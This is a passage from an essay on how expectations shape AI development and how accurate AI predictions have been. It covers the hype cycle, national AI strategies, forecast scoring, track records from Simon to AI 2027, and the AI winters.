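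Moore's law is weaker evidence for self-fulfilling prophecy than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006) found that reputation hard to reconcile with the law's actual performance. If a shared belief in yearly doubling had been enough to produce it, Moore would have had no reason to halve the predicted pace in 1975. He adjusted the target to what engineers could do, and the industry then organised itself around the new target.

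MIT Technology Review's *Great Expectations* says that innovators are generally bad at managing expectations and calls Moore's law a "magnificent exception". Chipmakers could count transistors every year and see at once who was behind. AI companies that predict AGI have no comparable number, so their suppliers and rivals cannot coordinate around the prediction in the same way.

### The hype cycle

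In the 1990s, the technology consultancy Gartner developed the hype cycle, a curve that shows how expectations of a new technology usually change. Expectations rise steeply after a technical breakthrough to a "peak of inflated expectations", drop into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recover gradually until the technology reaches a plateau, where people use it routinely. Companies use the curve to decide when to adopt a technology.

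Many technologies do not follow the curve. Belsunces Gonçalves cites a 2016 study in which Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert criticised it as inaccurate and too simple. Gene therapy fits reasonably well, since doctors now use several such treatments despite the collapse of 2000. Theranos's blood test never recovered, and the projects that Audétat describes as endlessly funded have yet to reach a trough. The curve shows a recovery for every technology, but some failures are permanent. A company that buys during the trough because it expects a recovery is making a forecast, and the curve is not evidence for it.

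Hype about AI may also move from one social group to another, sometimes under a new name, instead of fading. Galanos suggests this in *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence*, which draws on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain and documents from earlier periods of excitement, in 1960–75 and 1980–90. A fall in one group's enthusiasm may therefore mislead anyone who takes it for a fall in everyone's. Belsunces Gonçalves cites research by van Lente and two colleagues which found that hype recovers more easily when a technology has broad or ill-defined uses, because its promoters can redirect their promises after a disappointment.

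Audétat adds that Gartner takes part in the market it describes. If clients time their purchases by the curve, where Gartner places a technology on it could affect that technology's sales.

### Pictures of a desirable future

Governments can back an expectation with a vision of society as well as with money. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people hope to reach through science and technology. An expectation is about what a technology will do, while an imaginary also includes a view of how people ought to live. In 2009, Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They found that the American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a dangerous technology, while the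 dominant view in South Korea was of nuclear power as a means of national development.

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) looked for such pictures in fourteen documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, published between 2017 and 2021. The documents included official plans, the report of a White House summit and a speech by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Bareis and Katzenbach identified recurring themes, grouped them, and worked out how they combined into an argument.

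All four governments treated AI as inevitable. They also argued that a country that hesitates will lose to its competitors, and that the nation needs leadership because nobody knows exactly how things will turn out. Germany's high-tech strategy warned that in this transformation "the fast beat the slow". Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is inconsistent, since leaders would have little to decide if AI really were unstoppable.

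Governments differed much more in the futures they wanted. German documents promised ethical AI for manufacturing, and French ones promised a humane technology that would detect disease early and clean up city transport. The Trump administration described AI as a product of free enterprise that would empower American workers. China's plan described systems that would detect changes in the public's mood and give early warning of threats to social stability.

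Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help bring these futures about by funding them. The documents show that governments told similar stories and attached money to them, but not that the stories caused the spending. A government that had already decided to support its AI industry for commercial reasons would also have written a strategy to justify the decision. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to track budgets after a government changed its story. Bareis and Katzenbach say only that such visions "might" lock governments in, and they note that the American position changed substantially after the 2016 election.

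Oldenburg and Papyshev applied Jasanoff's idea to the camps in the AI debate by comparing texts from MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. They asked what future each text describes, who holds power and by what values, what science is for, and how much people can still change. MIRI puts survival first, Andreessen growth, and DAIR the needs of marginalised communities. Only DAIR treats refusing to build a technology as a central option.

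Despite these differences, Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three texts present the future as more or less settled unless people adopt the proposed remedy. Even DAIR, which objects to talk of inevitability, expects existing inequalities to deepen unless communities resist.

One text per camp cannot show how widely the camp's members share these views. Andreessen's manifesto is the work of one investor, and other enthusiasts may well accept some regulation. Oldenburg and Papyshev also chose manifesto-style texts, whose writers want to rally readers and so tend to leave out their doubts. DAIR's text is a research philosophy, so it covers government policy less than MIRI's does. Jasanoff's definition of an imaginary also requires many believers and the support of institutions, and a researcher cannot establish either from a single document. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions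 in government policies, but say they do not know whether the ideas reached policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route.

### Why outcomes alone cannot grade a prediction

In 2017 a schoolboy of about 16 told Audétat that robots would soon do everything and that what he was learning would be useless. *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* (2020) warns that experts' predictions about jobs can close off other possible futures by encouraging people to treat the effects of technology as settled. If many pupils gave up their studies because they shared the boy's view, employers would lack skilled staff and be more inclined to buy machines. His prediction would then appear to have been right. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists could have had a similar effect if medical schools had followed it.

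Conflicting forecasts can both be accurate when they determine whether a project gets funded. Suppose a project has a 0.7 probability of success with funding and 0.1 without it, and a funder pays whenever the published forecast is at least 0.5. If an optimist publishes 0.7, the funder pays, and the probability of success is 0.7. If a pessimist publishes 0.1, the funder declines, and the probability is 0.1. Over a hundred such projects, the optimist would see about seventy successes and the pessimist about ten, as each had forecast.

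The pessimist would have the better expected result under the Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. The optimist's expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. The pessimist's is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09, because an event that hardly ever happens is easier to score well on. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore talk the project down.

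The funder cannot tell from the score which forecast leads to the better decision. Funding raises the probability of success by 0.6, so if success is worth £100 million, the funding is worth £60 million on average. The project is then worth funding at a cost of £30 million but not at £80 million.

Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate, because people's response to it changes the risk. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.3 if people do nothing and 0.05 if they take precautions, and they take precautions only when the forecast is 0.1 or more. If a scientist publishes 0.3, people take precautions and the probability falls to 0.05. If she publishes 0.05, they do nothing and the probability is 0.3. Every other forecast is wrong too, because any forecast of 0.1 or more leads to a true probability of 0.05, and any lower one leads to 0.3.

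People would probably judge the scientist unfairly. If she published a probability of 0.3 in a hundred such cases and people acted on her warnings, about five disasters would happen instead of thirty. Critics would call her an alarmist, although her warnings had prevented about twenty-five disasters. To protect herself, she could publish two accurate probabilities, 0.3 if nobody acts and 0.05 if people do. But if people acted, nobody could check the 0.3, because they would see only what happened after they acted.

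Outcomes alone therefore cannot show whether a promise or a warning was sound. Judging it fairly also requires an estimate of what would have happened if the audience had reacted differently. People still disagree, for example, about whether programmers prevented widespread computer failures on 1 January 2000 or whether the warnings were exaggerated. Sceptics point out that countries that did not prepare thoroughly also had few failures. Comparing them with countries that did is an imperfect test of the warnings, but a better one than looking only at the small number of failures.

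Forecasters should not use this argument to excuse every error. Someone whose predicted disaster never came can claim credit only if people heeded the warning in a way that could have prevented it. AI laboratories did not stop training larger models after the open letter of 2023, so a pause cannot be the reason that disaster was avoided. A promoter who received all the money he asked for cannot blame a failure on his funders' lack of faith.

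### How much technical limits decide

The main objection to the sociology of expectations is that technical limits decide what happens, whatever people expect. The Technium, a blog by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, describes a curve of rising speeds that pointed to a Moon landing decades earlier than enthusiasts such as Arthur C. Clarke expected. Sputnik flew in 1957, as the curve predicted, and astronauts reached the Moon twelve years later. Kelly asks whether the curve was self-fulfilling or revealed a trend inherent in technology. Soviet engineers worked in secret and could hardly have coordinated with their American rivals, which favours the second answer. Van Gerven asks the same question about computer chips, whose progress might have been inevitable even without Moore.

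The Moon landing is weaker evidence for technological inevitability than it first appears. President Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man there before the end of the decade, and Congress paid for it. Nobody landed on the Moon in the fifty years after 1972, although engineers knew how to do it, because the money and the sense of obligation had gone.

The objection is stronger against the claim that shared belief is enough to make a prediction come true. Disco and van der Meulen go too far when they write that the technical procedures for making chips cannot explain why Moore's law held. Transistors can shrink a great deal and still work, and for decades smaller ones were also faster. If every aircraft manufacturer had agreed to a roadmap that doubled the speed of airliners every two years, they would have missed its targets almost at once.

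The invented project's probability of success was 0.7 with funding and 0.1 without, and the forecast mattered only because of that difference. If the probability had been 0.1 either way, the forecast would have had no effect on the result. Technical limits determine both probabilities, while expectations help to determine which one applies. So expectations can still affect which feasible technologies people build, how soon, and which alternatives they neglect. The evidence for this comes mostly from histories of single technologies, which researchers chose when they already knew how those technologies had turned out, so nobody can say how large the effect usually is.

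No one knows how much predictions of AGI affect its arrival. Company heads who predict it may bring it closer by attracting money and talented staff, but they cannot produce it if their methods don't work. A failure despite generous funding would therefore be stronger evidence against those methods than a failure after the money ran out.

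## How accurate predictions about AI have been

On 14 November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon gave a speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh, written with the computer scientist Allen Newell, that contains some of the best-known wrong dates in the history of AI. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, that computers would write music that critics valued, and that most psychological theories would take the form of programs or of statements about programs.

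In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, though mathematicians could argue about whether it was important. Nobody can judge the music prediction, because Simon and Newell did not say which critics had to approve. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes much of the address, including Simon's warning that successful programs were "still very few". The program he described most fully was his own, which found proofs of theorems.

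*citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998) is an email exchange about Simon's chess forecast, written a year after Deep Blue's win. Simon called his four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He may have been judging their direction rather than their dates. Anyone who had made plans based on the 1967 date would have judged them less successful.

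Simon went further in a 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, where he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. They could not do so in 1985. Critics also like to quote a 1970 *Life* magazine report that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in "three to eight years", but Minsky later disputed the quotation. It is fairer to judge him by his 1967 book, *Computation*, which predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. That forecast was also wrong, though its deadline was longer and less precise.

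### Studies of many predictions

Critics often generalise from cases like these. The standfirst of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) says of people who work in AI that "most of their predictions have been wrong". Testing that claim would require listing the predictions, including forgotten ones, and judging them all by the same rule. A few researchers have tried something similar.

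The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the most careful study, published in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), though it was about politics and economics rather than AI. From the 1980s he collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on public affairs, asking them to give probabilities for events such as changes of government. Most questions had three possible answers, roughly that something would stay the same, increase or decrease. The average expert did little better than someone who gave each answer an equal chance, and worse than a simple statistical extrapolation. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one, and the experts journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate.

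In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI that the institute now called MIRI had gathered. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates fell between 15 and 25 years after the prediction, whatever year it was made. A date in that range is near enough to interest people but far enough away that the forecaster may have retired by then. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of amateurs. Critics often repeated this finding, but in 2016 the research group AI Impacts reported that it resulted from an error in the analysis.

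Their study describes a pattern in the predicted dates but gives little evidence of their accuracy, since most of the dates had not arrived. Kurzweil's predictions are easier to check because he made many with near deadlines. In 2010 he assessed 147 of his own predictions for 2009, mostly from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, meaning only a year or two late, for a total of 86 per cent. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong judged about half of the book's predictions for 2009 to be true. His volunteers later judged more than half of the predictions for 2019 to be plainly false.

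Assessments of Kurzweil's predictions differ partly because he often predicted that something would be common or routinely used, and a sympathetic assessor can find an example of nearly anything. Some of his predictions were more specific. He expected that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer, but they were still typing most of it.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Because they published the list in advance, they could not later drop the predictions that failed. Richard Albright, a technology analyst, assembled a panel that judged that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. In computing and communications about 80 per cent had, far more than in the other fields. Kahn and Wiener may have been lucky that so many of their successes depended on the improvement of computer chips,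 the steadiest trend of the period.

### Recent forecasts by panels

Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from specialists and from "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In 2022 the institute put 172 questions to 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports how they did on the 38 questions with known answers.

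Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and specialists 8.6 per cent. Across this and three benchmarks, or standard tests, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that occurred, and specialists gave 24.6 per cent. The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' four forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' about 1 in 500.

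The forecasters made the opposite error about green technology, where they were too optimistic. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants did not beat two simple methods, which were to assume that nothing would change and to assume that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

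A different group predicted benchmark results much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
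|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Everyday computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
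| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Some respondents wrongly expected companies to withhold high scores on hacking tasks to avoid scrutiny. The error on revenue was larger. The survey had supplied an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. With the correct figure of $6.4 billion and threefold growth in a year, the highest rate that respondents commonly assumed, they would have predicted $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. A group that many people would call hype-prone had underestimated how much customers would pay for AI and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 were about as accurate over the one-year period as the rest.

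For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI scientists, economists and superforecasters. The median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. At the end of 2025, after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set contained only 15 problems, so the 14 per cent forecast meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 got five. Earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast was too low, but a difference of three or four problems is too small to show that five years of expected progress happened in a few weeks.

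### Scenarios that their authors mark

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, first graded its predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, they measured how fast it had moved relative to the scenario, so that 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

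The scenario, published in April 2025, placed the take-off from automated programming to superintelligence between early and late 2027, about 1.75 to 2.7 years away. Dividing those times by 0.65 to account for the delay gives about 2.7 to 4.2 years, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

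Lifland and Kokotajlo's figure of 65 per cent depends on several choices that they disclose. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power, which had grown roughly on schedule. If all 15 counted equally, the average would be 75 per cent and the median 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo instead averaged by category, which lowered the result. On one measure, the length of programming task that AI can complete, the pace was 104 per cent of that predicted by one version of their earlier model, and 66 per cent of that predicted by the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

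Some of the individual predictions in AI 2027 were inaccurate. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. The estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was also lower than predicted, mostly because the starting estimate had been revised down, according to a co-author's comment at the newsletter Second Thoughts. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

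In an update later in 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, and Kokotajlo used a figure of about 75. Some of the increase may come from how the team scored its predictions. It dropped older ones, including predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores that had turned out badly, although it also dropped late-2025 predictions about computing power. It counted as a miss the scenario's prediction of a government takeover of Chinese AI projects in mid-2026. Its largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

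The AI 2027 team deserves credit for publishing a spreadsheet that shows where its predictions were wrong, which most futurists never do. But the team chose which sentences to count as predictions. In the discussion under a copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, one reader noted that the team could grade benchmarks and revenue precisely, but that nobody could grade its claims about whether a model's goals were safe until something went wrong.

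Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on an earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, says that "he got it all right" but lists exceptions. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not come.

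*Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. It rates four others as still open or too early to judge. The scorecard states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes bias in the ratings easier to notice.

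### Moving dates for AGI

Most forecasts of AGI cannot be checked yet, but researchers can track how they change. AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, almost the same year as in a 2016 survey. In 2023 the year was 2047. The 2023 respondents also gave an even chance that machines could fully automate every occupation by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

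In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus put the first general AI system about fifty years away. By early 2025 the median date was around 2031. It then moved a year or two later during 2025, and the estimates behind *AI 2027* also moved later in that period. The academics' date last moved earlier and the online forecasters' date moved later, so the two are closer but still more than a decade apart. The two groups' definitions also differ. The Metaculus system must, among other things, be able to assemble a complicated model car.

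The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives later dates again. In 2026 its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it arrives this century. AI counts as AGI under its definition only if it surpasses the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) objects that the institute asked what share of panellists would choose each of three descriptions of progress by 2030, then reported these shares as if they were probabilities. If everyone were sure that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid progress", the chance that rapid progress would be the panel's verdict could still be zero.

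Anthropic expects AI systems to match top human experts by early 2027. This is one of the most specific company forecasts that will fall due soon, though people could still argue over whether it had come true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes a more precise version, gives it a probability of around 6 per cent, and says it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted intermediate steps that others could check sooner. Such steps matter because forecasters can postpone their deadlines, as Musk has done. He said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions*, a forum review, judges mostly false, and he has since moved the deadline to the end of 2027.

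### Radiologists and programmers

Hinton's 2016 forecast that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, has been wrong about employment. In 2025, American training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology, and hospitals struggled to fill vacancies. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

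Hinton's forecast about radiology was much more accurate about the software than about radiologists' jobs. Some evidence for the software's ability comes from a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists who used AI to screen mammograms found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working in the usual way, and had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. But radiologists still made the decisions, and mammography is only one kind of scan.

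By September 2025, the deadline for Amodei's forecast about code, there was no sign that AI was writing 90 per cent of the world's software. In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic, but when pressed he said it was true of many teams there, not all. In June 2026 Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May.

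By Anthropic's own figures, his forecast was several months too early for the company itself, and his claim that AI might write essentially all code by March 2026 was even more premature. But the share of Anthropic's code written by AI had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so anyone who dismissed his forecast as a sales pitch and expected little change would have been further off, at least about Anthropic. The figure is self-reported, and it counts code rather than decisions about what to build.

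### Sceptics' predictions

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, wrote that chess programs could not yet play even at amateur level. Two years later Mac Hack, a program from MIT, beat him. AI researchers enjoyed his defeat, but Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had never said they could not improve. His objection was fair, though many readers had taken his remark as a prediction. Readers often take sceptics' descriptions of current AI as predictions, and sceptics don't always discourage this.

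In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. His sceptical forecast had a deadline, a clear test and money behind it, and he made it shortly after Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion had failed. Levy won the bet in 1978, and a computer beat him in 1989.

In a January 2022 interview, Yann LeCun said that no amount of training on text would teach a machine that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. But ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of that year. His broader view, that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, is harder to test and remains open.

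Marcus's record is harder to score. His March 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared a year before GPT-4, which was much more capable than its predecessors. If "wall" meant that progress would stop, he was wrong. But he also wrote that larger models would not become reliably truthful, and language models still make things up. His more recent forecasts are easier to score. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he forecast that no single system would solve more than four of a published list of tasks by the end of the year, which can be checked by counting the tasks solved.

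People who aren't sceptics can also underestimate how fast AI will progress. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra built an influential model that estimated when transformative AI would arrive from how much computation the human brain and evolution had used. A retrospective quoted in the discussion under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make training 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, that is the difference between a less than fourfold gain and a 243-fold gain. Her 30 per cent figure came mostly from a study of an easy image-recognition task, where progress was slower than at the frontier. One critic had correctly objected that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses, although he expected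 the error to come from Moore's law.

### What a track record can show

People remember predictions that were spectacularly right or wrong. Suppose a thousand people each publish a forecast that has a 1 per cent chance of coming true. About ten of the forecasts will come true, and journalists will interview those ten people rather than the other 990. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay contained many separate predictions, so luck is a weaker explanation for its success than it would be for a single correct forecast, but the essay still became famous after many of them had come true. People also remember failures selectively. Critics quote Simon's chess forecast more often than Levy's bet, although both concerned almost the same question.

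Forecasters' accuracy can be measured if they write down a set of forecasts with probabilities before the outcomes are known and then mark all of them. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) did this on a small scale. For each of five subjects, it named an easier task that AI had an 80 per cent chance of doing during the year and a harder one with a 20 per cent chance. If those probabilities are right, about five of the ten should happen. Ten results are too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a fairly good one, and in August the forecaster was already marking them with a lot of help from two AI models.

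The 2022 tournament is the best available test of whether accuracy on short-term questions is related to forecasts of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions that had come due and compared their estimates of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were close to zero for every long-term risk, and none was statistically significant. That may be because short-term forecasting skill does not carry over to long-term questions, or because 38 questions are too few to identify skilled forecasters.

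Waiting will not quickly settle disagreements about whether AI will wipe out humanity. Suppose one person puts the chance of this happening by 2036 at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. If people are still alive in 2036, that will favour the second person's forecast by a factor of only 1.1, because the first expected survival with a probability of 0.9 and the second with 0.99. If humanity has been wiped out, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. The two can narrow their disagreement sooner only if both say what they expect to see before 2036.

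One of the tournament's medium-term questions is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and specialists at 9 per cent.

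## How predictions affect funding

According to the usual history of AI, researchers promise too much, funders pay, the results disappoint, and funding and interest then fall in an "AI winter". By most accounts there have been two winters, in the mid-1970s and around 1990. American support for machine translation had collapsed before the first.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer that turned more than sixty Russian sentences into English. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), called the result "an unqualified success". It also included a forecast by Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines "may well" translate important kinds of text in several languages. The machine had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules that covered every sentence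 in the demonstration. Hutchins (2004), a historian of machine translation, found that the newspapers all noted how small the experiment was but also printed Dostert's forecast. Even with Dostert's hedge, a test with 250 words could hardly support a forecast with any date.

The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation paid for machine translation research for about a decade. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. The committee's chapter on *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* put the government's spending at some $20 million over ten years, more than it paid for all its translation in one year. People still repeat that figure, but Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996) argues that $12–13 million is closer. The committee's total included $1.4 million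 for linguistic research that had little to do with translation, and much of the military money probably went to computer equipment.

*Language and Machines*, a 1966 report by the National Academy of Sciences, described early demonstrations of machine translation as "deceptively encouraging". In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers worked 21 per cent more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. When human editors corrected the output, the Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver an average document, while outside contractors usually took a little over 65.

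Much of the committee's case was about the supply of and demand for translation, not the quality of the machines. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time one, so even a much better machine would have had to compete with cheap, underused translators. English was already the main language of science, and studies suggested that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less.

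Hutchins credits the report with ending substantial American funding for some twenty years, but he also shows that some of the cuts came before it. Georgetown, the source of the famous promise, received nothing after 1963, three years before the report came out. Projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had also ended by then, while those at Wayne State and Texas continued into the 1970s. Dostert's longer deadline had passed in January 1959, so officials kept paying for years after the prediction failed.

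The committee also did not want to abandon the study of language by computer. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, wrote a separate statement recommending $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. He had been asked for it because of fear that the report might end support for that research too. By the committee's count, the government had spent less than that on machine translation, $2 million a year. Disappointment with what had been promised helped cause the collapse in machine translation, but the committee could recommend cuts so firmly because the government had no pressing need for the product.

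### The Lighthill report and the first winter

In 1971 Brian Flowers, who ran Britain's Science Research Council, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, to assess AI research. Lighthill spent thirty-nine days on the assessment. He divided the field into industrial automation, computer studies of the brain, and a "bridge" between them, which was mostly attempts to build general-purpose robots. He saw value in the first two but very little in the bridge.

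His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. A program that chooses among ten options at each step must consider ten billion sequences to look ten steps ahead. A computer ten times as fast would let it look only one step further. Some researchers had promised useful systems because they expected faster machines to scale up their small demonstrations, but speed alone could not do that.

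The council published Lighthill's survey in 1973 with replies from other scientists (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill. Donald Michie, who led much of the work at Edinburgh, went on complaining into the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and too hasty. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, that the government then ended support for AI in all but two universities. Histories tend to describe the cut in universities rather than pounds, so its size is hard to judge.

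The historian Jon Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's correspondence that the council had steered Lighthill before he started. The Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs. Lighthill had also held throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he was unlikely to admire a project whose main goal was to understand intelligence in general. Edinburgh also had personal quarrels, and other departments resented a group that attracted publicity and did little teaching. The council may have wanted an independent reason for a decision it was already inclined to make.

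American funding for AI fell for partly different reasons. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose. The department's research agency, now called DARPA, had funded most of the country's AI research. In 1971 the agency asked for a system, to be built within five years, that could understand connected speech from a vocabulary of a thousand words. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, met the target in 1976, though it accepted only a restricted range of sentences. DARPA still declined to fund a follow-on programme, which suggests that broken promises were not the only reason for the cuts.

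### The race with Japan and the second winter

In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge. It spent more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates. The project affected budgets elsewhere before its results were known. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that Japan might take the lead in computing. DARPA then spent about $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing programme, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). Britain, which had cut its AI research a decade earlier, set up the Alvey programme with £200 million of public money and £150 million from industry. Together, these responses cost far more than the Japanese project, although they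 also paid for chips and ordinary software.

Much of the commercial hope for AI rested on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. *Artificial intelligence* (Hirsch-Kreinsen, 2023) dates the start of the German boom to a 1980 lecture in Germany in which Feigenbaum promoted expert systems. It describes AI as a "promising technology", one that depends on promises to attract allies and money, much as the sociology of expectations would predict. By the end of the 1980s few German firms were using expert systems, which had brought far smaller benefits than expected. Companies sharply cut their AI research, and private money for the country's new AI institutes shrank.

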